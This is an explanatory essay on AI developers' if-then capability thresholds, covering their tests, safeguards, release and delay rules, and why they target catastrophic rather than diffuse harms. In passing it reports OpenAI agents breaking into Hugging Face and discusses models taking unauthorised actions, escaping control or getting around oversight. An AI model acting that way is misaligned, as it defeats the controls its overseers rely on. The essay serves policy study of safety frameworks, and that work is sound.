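# If-then capability thresholds in AI safety: why developers apply them to catastrophic risks and not to diffuse harms

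## What if-then commitments are and what makes a harm diffuse

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that, if one of its models turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, it will have specified safeguards in place before continuing the work or releasing the model. Since 2023, at least a dozen AI companies have published safety policies built around such commitments. The commitments cover a few dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up or take over AI research. They mostly don't cover biased output, misinformation or the emotional effects of chatbots, which companies address through usage policies, training and monitoring after release.

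The usual explanation for this split is that the harms differ. A weapons attack is a sudden event that a developer can prepare for, while bias or loneliness builds up slowly across many people, and it is hard to say when anyone should have stopped. Whether this explanation holds depends on what an if-then commitment requires and on what "diffuse" means.

### The four parts of the promise

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes the commitments as taking the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be ..." He adds that the developer will, if necessary, delay deployment or development so that the mitigations are ready in time. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic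 and OpenAI through her.

An if-then commitment has four parts. Capability X is the trigger, a described level of ability at which the commitment takes effect. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and most companies call it a capability threshold. The developer uses a test to determine whether a model has reached that level or come near it. Y is the safeguard, which can be any measure that lowers the risk from the capability, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, restricting access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief would need to run a copy). The last part is the promise to delay, without which a developer could release the model before its safeguards were ready.

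Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment involves a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the trigger when its advice would give that user a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. From then on, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Testing for the trigger directly would require people to build and release real weapons, so developers use easier substitutes.

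Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects this capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can make the same promise, because the sceptic expects to do little more than test for it.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is an example of an if-then commitment in practice. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold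 and required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model it had classified as Critical. The threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for tightening its controls.

### Where the idea came from

ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, developed the idea in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of a good policy: limits (the trigger), protections (the safeguard), evaluation (the test), response (the delay) and accountability (how outsiders can check that a developer keeps its word). Anthropic (2023) had published the first company policy of this type a week earlier, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. That autumn,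 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on companies to make "if-then" commitments.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a 27-page framework, which Axios covered in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) introduced Google DeepMind's in May 2024. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had such policies, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the policies focused mainly on weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds large differences in how specific the policies' thresholds are and in which risks they address.

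The promise to delay has proved the least stable part of if-then commitments. Anthropic originally committed to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and leaves the world no safer. They add that the old commitment had always contained an escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, but it presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. One of the best-known examples of an if-then commitment therefore now meets the strict definition only partly.

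### How large a catastrophe has to be

Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated minimum, and the minimums in use differ widely. Anthropic set the first one in 2023, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses nearly the same figures for what it calls "severe harm", and counts grave injuries as well as deaths.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower threshold. It calls a risk catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion worth of property. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape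 from its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet this law and the European Union's rules, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but leaves out the serious injuries that the California definition counts. OpenAI therefore uses two thresholds, whose dollar amounts differ at least a hundredfold, and acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

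In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Anthropic's current policy no longer sets a number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. OpenAI's higher threshold may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

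None of these numbers would by itself exclude slow or scattered harms. A loss of $200 for each of a billion people adds up to $200 billion, which exceeds even OpenAI's higher floor. Other conditions attached to the numbers exclude such a loss. California's definition uses the phrase "single incident", which on a plain reading covers sixty deaths in one attack but not sixty deaths over a year in sixty unconnected conversations. Anthropic's first policy covered only damage that a model causes directly, and set aside "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but out of scope. OpenAI asks, among other things, that the harm be immediate or beyond remedy. These conditions separate the two groups of harms at least as much as size does.

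### Four features of a diffuse harm

Karnofsky describes the harms on the other side of that line as ones that "build up over many relatively smaller incidents". He does not name the category, but "diffuse harm" is a convenient label for it. A diffuse harm consists of many small or hard-to-trace effects across many people, with no single event that marks its start. This definition combines four features, and a harm can have some of them without the others.

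A diffuse harm consists of many small effects, so it is large only in total, and no single case would justify holding back a model. It begins gradually, so nobody can say exactly when it started. It also depends on context and scale of use. The same answer may be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, and the total harm grows with the number of people who use the system. Its cause is uncertain because other factors produce the same outcome, and the model's share is hard to separate from theirs.

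These features cause problems for different parts of an if-then commitment. Gradual onset makes it hard to choose a trigger. Dependence on context weakens a developer's pre-release tests of the model alone. If the cause is uncertain, it is unclear which safeguard would help or whether an existing one is working. A harm with only one of the features might suit a threshold quite well with some adjustment, so it is better to consider the four separately than to treat diffuseness as a single quality.

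A diffuse harm can still be severe. Climate change, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a problem that took decades to acknowledge and confront, is a large harm that built up from countless small emissions. The $200 loss above is trivial for most people who bear it but enormous in total.

Both diffuse and discrete harms can be present or future, so the date of a harm is a poor guide to whether a threshold would suit it. In debates that set "current harms" against "future risks", the diffuse harms are often the current ones. Bengio and colleagues observe that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are already evident, and both are largely diffuse. But the break-in at Hugging Face was a discrete event that has already happened, and a slow loss of trust in public information could lie mostly in the future.

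### Three cases

A first example is a single engineered pathogen that someone with basic training makes with a model's help and releases. This case has almost none of the four features. One user is enough, so the danger does not depend on wide adoption, and the release happens on a specific date. For a sense of scale, Karnofsky cites estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19. An epidemic spreads from person to person over months, and investigators might argue for years about where it began. But each death is a grave harm in its own right, and a developer can describe beforehand how the model's advice could lead to an outbreak and try to block that route.

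The harm from a hiring tool that disadvantages a group has about half the features of a diffuse harm, but it lacks the ones that matter most for testing. Suppose employers would otherwise call back 10 percent of the group's applicants, and the tool lowers this to 8 percent. Among 100,000 of these applicants, 2,000 lose a callback, and hardly any of them can find out that they did. The individual effects are fairly small, and the total depends on how many employers use the tool, for which jobs and with which applicants. However, the harm can begin in full as soon as an employer switches the tool on. The cause is uncertain for each rejected applicant but much less so for the group, because an auditor can give the tool matched applications that differ only in the sign of group membership and compare the results.

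Suppose that a chatbot makes 3 in every 1,000 of its users more isolated. With 100 million users, that is 300,000 people. No single conversation need contain anything objectionable. The change takes weeks or months and depends on who the users are and what else is in their lives. Comparing heavy and light users would not show whether the chatbot caused the isolation, since lonely people may seek it out in the first place. A trial would need many thousands of participants to detect so rare an effect. This harm has all four features, so if any harm is hard to set a threshold for, this one should be.

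### The argument for keeping thresholds to catastrophic risks

Karnofsky holds that if-then commitments suit risks where prevention is feasible and important. He thinks harms that accumulate over many incidents may be too hard to prepare for, and that it may be best to notice them and react. He presents this briefly, as a limitation of the method. He does not sort risks by subject, and his later list of six candidate tripwires includes one for large-scale persuasion.

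1. If-then commitments need a discrete trigger, a valid test and a matching safeguard.
2. Catastrophic risks supply these.
3. Diffuse harms do not.
4. So developers should keep capability thresholds for catastrophic risks.

Premise 1 follows more or less from the form of the promise. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about the world, and each can fail without the other. If premise 2 is false, because the tests for weapons or cyberattack are vague or easy to dispute, the argument counts against all thresholds and gives no reason to treat diffuse harms differently. Premise 3 is a claim about a whole class of harms, and the hiring tool already casts some doubt on it. One objection to premise 3 is that diffuse harms seem to lack a trigger and a test only because developers measure what a model can do, when they could instead set thresholds on how often it behaves harmfully and how far it changes what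 people believe or do.

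## How a capability threshold is built, from threat model to safeguard

Developers build a capability threshold by working backwards from a catastrophe they want to prevent. They work out what a model would have to be able to do before that catastrophe became likely, then look for a test of that ability and a safeguard against its misuse. Each step uses the result of the one before, which is why premise 1 requires a trigger, a valid test and a matching safeguard together. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability is a useful example because the company has published most of the steps, including its model Astra's test scores.

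### From the harm to the ability it requires

A threat model describes who could cause which harm with an AI model, and by what steps. OpenAI keeps one for each area its Preparedness Framework tracks, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, approves them. The threat model behind the High threshold concerns terrorists without a state's resources who want to make a biological or chemical weapon of a known kind. OpenAI worries that a capable enough model would make such attacks significantly more likely and more frequent.

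Developers next ask what the model would need to be able to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has the clearest definition, identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets a "Critical Capability Level" at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm. A threshold that required more than this minimum, such as the ability to plan and carry out a whole attack alone, would miss a model that supplies only the advice a novice lacks. But nearly every modern model would meet a threshold that required only a good knowledge of biology.

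OpenAI places its High threshold between these extremes. A model reaches it if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The difference between what a person can do with the model and without it is called uplift.

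Fixing the comparison at 2021 lets OpenAI measure the cumulative effect of successive models. If it compared each model with the one before, a series of small improvements could enable a novice to make a weapon without any single model providing much uplift. Google similarly measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

The threat model also has to identify where novices get stuck. OpenAI hypothesizes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that one of the main bottlenecks is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing the work. A model that could only repeat published facts would not remove this bottleneck. The later steps in building the threshold depend on this hypothesis, because if novices mostly fail for some other reason, OpenAI's tests measure the wrong ability.

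### Tests that stand in for the ability

Developers cannot test for the dangerous ability directly, so they use proxy evaluations, tests whose scores stand in for that ability. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. When it wants more evidence, it adds slower "deep dives", such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or laboratory studies with human participants.

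OpenAI uses four automated tests for the High biological threshold, all about laboratory troubleshooting. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, this is the score a person would get by choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. On the other three, it is roughly the score that only the top fifth of the experts exceeded. Astra's results were as follows:

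| Test | Questions | Warning score | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The warning scores are less exact than they look. OpenAI had 12 experts take the unpublished protocols test, so the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the third-best person. It had even less evidence for setting cut-offs at the Critical level, the stage above High. It based the preliminary Critical cut-offs for three of the four current tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that each was difficult to set. Astra reached none of the Critical cut-offs.

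The comparison is with experts even though the threat model is about novices, presumably because a novice needs a good adviser and a model that troubleshoots better than most experts could be one. But a question set can't show whether a novice would understand the advice or manage to follow it in the lab. Laboratory uplift studies come closer because they measure what people achieve with a model's help, and OpenAI acknowledges that further studies of this kind could change its conclusion about Astra.

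### Drawing out the model's full ability

The last column of the table accounts for refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology. The raw score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although the model may know the right one, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adds the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60 and lifts Astra from well below the warning score to well above it. Astra passes three of the four tests with the adjustment and only two without it.

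A test is meant to measure what the adversary in the threat model, who may work hard at it, could get out of the AI model. Refusals are one of several things that can make the result too low. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in stages). If the company plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for testers to retrain the model as an attacker might. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and also tested a version without the usual refusals.

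Google also worries that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than it does. For that risk, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

Even a thorough test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing this way because someone may later find a better prompt or tool. For example, a model that scores 45 percent on a test might score 60 percent six months later with the same weights. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, only that the testers didn't find it.

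A proxy can also overstate the risk. A model might answer every troubleshooting question correctly and still be of little use to a novice with contaminated equipment and no experience. Better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, makes the score a more accurate measure of what the model can do on the test, but it doesn't make the test any more like the real task.

### From a warning to a decision about the threshold

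Since a model can improve considerably between assessments, a developer needs a warning before it reaches the dangerous level. Google uses "alert thresholds", which it sets a little below its Critical Capability Levels. Suppose 60 points on some test would mark the critical level and new models usually gain 5 points between assessments. An alert at 58 would come too late, because the next model could pass 60 before anyone tested it. An alert at 50 would leave about two rounds of assessment before the critical level. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert.

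An alert requires Google to assess the model more closely and write a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it means that what happens after an alert depends on Google's judgement as well as the score fixed in advance.

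OpenAI's procedure is similar. Its staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, and the OpenAI Safety Advisory Group weighs them together with other evidence, such as how reliable each test is. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for further investigation. The company's leadership then makes a decision, which the board can reverse.

This left OpenAI a lot of room for judgment with Astra. Astra fell short on one test, and OpenAI thinks two of the three it passed may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the test to tell them apart. As a precaution, the company still decided to treat Astra as High. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report for an earlier product, describes the same approach. The company activated the High safeguards for that product without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe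 biological harm.

OpenAI also acted as a precaution against cyberattack risk. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began tightening its controls at once, more than three weeks before it announced a firm finding. In practice, the condition that triggers an if-then commitment can therefore be weaker than the written threshold, since a developer may act when it can no longer show that a model is below that threshold.

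### Safeguards that fit the threat

Once a model counts as High in biology, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before outside release, and strong security for the weights. To choose the protections, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen in the planned release. They match each one with safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a minimum result.

A developer might argue that a malicious novice cannot get the help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass refusals). The developer might also argue that monitoring would catch the person before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or it might restrict the most sensitive help to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These safeguards block the person described in the threat model but leave the ability in the model, so a trusted vaccine researcher could still use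 it.

Securing the weights matters because a thief who had them could remove the refusals and escape the monitoring. The security needed also depends on the threat model. For its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level, Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, reasoning that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be very capable thieves. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, it recommends much stronger security, because whoever stole that model could quickly develop other dangerous capabilities.

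The type of safeguard varies too. At the High level for cyberattack, but not for biology, OpenAI also requires protections against the model's own unauthorised actions during large-scale internal use, because a model that is good at breaking into systems might get past the company's controls.

Next, someone has to check that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that covers each route to harm, how well the matching safeguard works, how much risk remains and what the evidence leaves uncertain. The company used to rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, but now calls that approach flawed. One weakness is that a determined attacker may still be able to jailbreak a model that refuses plain test questions. The current framework suggests measures such as how often expert attackers succeed with given resources and how quickly staff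 fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

Google assesses the remaining risk in much the same way. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Neither company puts a number on the risk it will accept. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google requires an "acceptable" level of risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, and that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems fair for the safeguards half of the promise, because an outsider can compare a published test score with a published cut-off but has no comparable way to check that a safeguard is sufficient.

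### Release, delay or halt

Once it has both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. At the High level, OpenAI promises to delay only the release. It may continue developing the model, with the required security controls, while it prepares the other protections.

The Critical level is for unprecedented kinds of threat. In biology, a model would reach it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making one without human intervention. Safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A model this capable could cause harm before any customer used it, through theft, a malicious employee or its own unauthorised actions. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also says it will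 "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level for cyberattack first. The company worked out the new controls as it went along. OpenAI says smaller-scale training continued under stricter rules while it held back a large run, which restarted on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

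Developers are still revising their frameworks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It added that it was working on a framework to codify this requirement. By early December it appeared not to have published a successor to its 2025 framework. Version 3.1 of Google's framework dates from April 2026.

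Google divides the risks differently. Its Critical Capability Levels are for severe harm and cover weapons, cyberattack, AI research and, on an exploratory basis, harmful manipulation. In April Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers the same weapons threats on a smaller scale. Another covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Models at these lower levels need a proportionate assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

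Google also has no direct equivalent of OpenAI's rule for Critical models. It requires protections against misuse only before external release. Adequate security for the model weights is the one condition that also applies to further development.

At both companies, the safeguard a threshold triggers can depend partly on what rivals have done. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's. Google may count a similar public model with weak safeguards as evidence that its own release adds little risk.

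### Which abilities make good triggers

A developer could try to build a threshold this way for many abilities, so it needs a way to choose among them. OpenAI has five criteria for deciding which risks to track. In his December 2024 paper on tripwires, Karnofsky proposes five conditions for the triggering ability and explains the reason for each.

The ability must belong to a plausible threat model, in which widely releasing an AI model with that ability, without special precautions, would add to the risks society already faces. The safeguards must also be potentially difficult to put in place. If an easy fix exists, a developer should apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, and a conditional promise adds nothing. Advance commitments are most useful when the safeguard requires long preparation or new research, as with refusals that users cannot bypass.

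Karnofsky also requires that the potential damage be very high even after society has reacted. In his example, a model might be extremely useful to fraudsters, but the early cases would prompt banks to invest in better detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses grew too large. This condition rules out many candidates, and it makes the speed of the harm matter, since a slower harm leaves more time to react.

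The ability should also be one that could emerge relatively soon, and its description should be specific enough to guide what Karnofsky calls a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons threat, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but developers can use it to choose cheaper ones. If passing the limit eval requires a certain skill, then failing a cheaper test of that skill is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If a model passes the limit eval, developers have no harder practical test to run, and Karnofsky thinks they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

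OpenAI's four tests fit this scheme only loosely. If each measured something strictly necessary, Astra's failure on the published protocols would have been a strong reason to place it below the High threshold. OpenAI instead treated the tests as informative but imperfect indicators and weighed that failure against the three passes. This is the more cautious approach when the tests disagree, but it makes a failed test less reassuring than it would be under Karnofsky's scheme.

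### What the construction needs from a risk

This process works only if a risk has three properties. The first is a bottleneck ability, which a model must have before the harm becomes likely. In the biological example, this is practical troubleshooting. Because of the bottleneck, a developer can infer that a model with low ability poses low risk. Google uses this inference when it treats a model below all of its capability levels as acceptable to develop and release, reasoning that such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to the harm. The inference would fail if much weaker models could do the same damage, or if the damage depended mainly on how many people used the model.

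The developer must also be able to test for the ability before release, while there is still time to prepare. Biological risks suit such testing fairly well, because much of the danger lies in the quality of the model's advice, which testers can assess in the laboratory. It is harder to learn how a novice would use that advice, but an uplift study can examine this with a modest number of volunteers. Such a test would be much less useful if the harm appeared only after months of ordinary use.

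The last requirement is a safeguard that removes the ability or controls who can use it. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks all make it harder for a novice to get the model's help. Developers can apply them strictly and lose little, because few ordinary users need detailed advice on the most dangerous laboratory work. If millions of people used the same ability every day for harmless purposes, and nobody could tell which uses were harmful, a safeguard strict enough to stop the harm would also block most of what the model was for.

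## When a fixed cut-off is a good rule: sudden and gradual harm

The claim that thresholds don't suit diffuse harms is appealing in large part because a sudden harm seems to have an obvious cut-off, while any cut-off for a gradual harm seems arbitrary.

A harm can be sudden in time, like an attack that happens on a particular day, or sudden in capability, meaning that models below some level add almost nothing to it and models above that level add a great deal. Speed in time affects how long people have to react, but the best place for a capability threshold depends on how harm changes with capability. A harm that takes years to unfold could still begin with a jump in what models can do.

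### Two harm curves

Suppose a test gives each AI model a capability score c between 0 and 100. H(c) is the expected harm that a safeguard would avert in a model with that score, and M is the safeguard's total burden, including the useful work it blocks. A developer should apply the safeguard when H(c) exceeds M. M is 50 throughout, and all the numbers are illustrative.

For a sudden harm, H might be 1 for every model that scores below 70 and 500 for every model that scores 70 or more, perhaps because models that score at least 70 can get a novice through the hardest step of making a weapon. The right cut-off is then 70. If the developer mistakenly sets it at 80, it releases a model that scores 75 without the safeguard. That saves 50 but causes 500 of avoidable harm, a net loss of 450.

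If harm instead rises in step with capability, so that H = c, the best cut-off is 50, where harm begins to exceed the cost of the safeguard, even though harm does not jump at that score. If the developer sets the cut-off at 60, a model that scores 55 goes without the safeguard. It causes 55 of avoidable harm while the developer saves 50, so the net loss is only 5.

| Harm | Right cut-off | Loss if the cut-off is 10 points too high | Loss if it is 10 points too low |
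|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70 | 450 (model at 75) | 49 (model at 65) |
| Gradual | 50 | 5 (model at 55) | 5 (model at 45) |

For models spread evenly over the whole scale, setting the cut-off 10 points too high increases the average loss per model by 45 in the sudden case and 0.5 in the gradual case. With an error of 20 points, the increases are 90 and 2. A roughly correct cut-off therefore does nearly as well as a perfect one when harm is gradual, so it matters less that there may well be no way to say exactly where such harm becomes unacceptable.

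A better reason to doubt thresholds for gradual harms is that developers can apply many real safeguards in degrees, whereas in the illustration they apply the safeguard in full or not at all. A company can review 1 percent of conversations or 10 percent. If it can match its effort to the harm, a single cut-off gives up some of that flexibility. It gives up much less when the harm is sudden, because few models fall between harmless and disastrous.

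### Harm that depends on how people use the model

A capability cut-off fails more seriously when the harm depends on something other than capability. Suppose two companies build products on the same AI model, which scores 65 for capability. One product has 10,000 users and the other has 500 million. Each product harms one user in 1,000, and each harmed user suffers 0.001 units of harm. The total harm (users × rate × severity) is 0.01 units for the small product and 500 for the large one, a 50,000-fold difference.

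No capability cut-off can treat both products correctly. With a cut-off of 60, the small company pays 50 to avert 0.01 of harm. With a cut-off of 70, the large company causes 500 of harm it could have prevented for 50. A cut-off on the number of users would do better, since the harm reaches 50 at 50 million users. But the rate and severity of harm also change with who the users are and what they want from the product, so a user count would not be enough for long.

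The cost of the safeguard may also grow with use, for example if staff have to review conversations. If harm and cost both grew in proportion to the number of users, that number would cancel out and the decision would depend on harm per user, which a developer might be able to estimate before release. Scale alone therefore doesn't always rule out a threshold on the model. The harder cases are those where harm per user also varies between settings.

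*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the illustration, the 50 units are a risk threshold, and the score of 70 is the capability threshold that follows from it for the sudden harm. The risk threshold gives the right answer for the two products, but no capability threshold does.

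Koessler and her co-authors accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, even for weapons or cyberattacks, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. They still recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and much more uncertain than test results. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

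Part of that reasoning is weaker for diffuse harms. These harms affect so many people that they can produce plenty of data, although it may be hard to tell how much of the harm the model caused. Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting discrimination and disinformation just because they are harder to measure, and call for work on suitable metrics. But they think risk thresholds for developers may be especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. This partly supports developers' choice to apply capability thresholds to catastrophic risks and not to diffuse harms.

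### Why sudden harms need a safety margin

So far we have assumed that the developer knows each model's true score. In practice it has only an estimate, and this matters far more when the harm is sudden. Let p be the chance that a model's true capability is 70 or above. The expected harm is 500p + 1(1 − p), which exceeds 50 when p is above about 10 percent. The developer should therefore apply the safeguard even when it thinks the model is probably still below the dangerous level.

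The margin needed depends on how accurate the test is. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer knows nothing else about the model, the best cut-off on the measured score is about 63.5. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it falls to about 57. A worse catastrophe also requires a wider margin. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 500, a 1 percent chance of having crossed the line would justify the safeguard.

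The best cut-off for the gradual harm stays at 50, with no such margin, if testers are as likely to overestimate a model as to underestimate it, because the errors then cancel out on average. If testers tend to underestimate models, as they may when they fail to draw out a model's full ability, the developer should lower both cut-offs.

This margin is separate from the one Google builds into its alert thresholds to allow for progress between assessments. A developer facing a sudden harm needs both. The calculation also helps explain why OpenAI applied its High safeguards to Astra without proof that the model could enable a novice to make a weapon. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gives OpenAI's framework a score of only 10 percent for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework attaches no probabilities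 to its descriptions of unacceptable harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would act on a 10 percent chance that a model had crossed the threshold or wait until the chance was 50 percent.

### Prices and quantities

The nearest general result comes from economics. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asks how a regulator should control something like air pollution when it is unsure what cleaner air will cost firms. The regulator could order a fixed amount of clean-up, or set a price, such as a pollution tax, and let firms decide how much to clean up. With perfect information, the two methods give the same result. Under uncertainty, a price lets firms do less when clean-up is expensive, which saves money but leaves the amount of clean air uncertain.

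Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is:

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures how unsure the regulator is about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. B″ and C″ are the curvatures of the benefits and costs, or how quickly marginal benefit and marginal cost change with quantity. B″ is negative and C″ is positive, so the sign of their sum determines which method is better. If σ² is 4 and C″ is 1, a sharply curved benefit with B″ = −3 gives Δ = −4, and the fixed quantity is better. A flatter benefit with B″ = −0.5 gives Δ = 1, and the price is better.

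A fixed quantity is most useful where a small miss does a lot of damage. Weitzman gives the example of a river just polluted enough to be unfit for swimming. The pollution may build up slowly, but the benefit of clean water changes rapidly around that level. He also imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for each flight might attract the cheapest planes, but too few could turn up.

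Weitzman's result applies loosely to AI because, like the harm curves, it supports a firm limit where harm changes steeply. His formula does not apply directly. It compares two ways of controlling an amount that firms choose, while a capability threshold triggers a safeguard. It also assumes smooth curves and fairly small uncertainty about cost, so it can't describe a jump from 1 to 500. Developers setting thresholds are often most unsure about the harm, but uncertainty about benefits, which here means the harm avoided, has no effect in Weitzman's basic formula. Companies also don't currently put a price on diffuse harms, and their usual methods are closer to flexible management than to a tax.

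Later work also weakens the link between gradual harm and flexible control. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, considers a regulator that knows the average harm from each unit of consumption but not which consumers cause most of it. To get the best result in the worst case, the regulator should set a ceiling on how much each person may consume, even if it could use any price schedule. Better information about how harm varies with demand can make a uniform tax the best choice instead. A fixed limit can therefore make sense for a scattered harm because the regulator knows too little for a more flexible rule to do better. But Kang's ceiling applies to use, so an AI version would look more like a daily limit on chatbot use than a capability threshold.

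### Rules and standards

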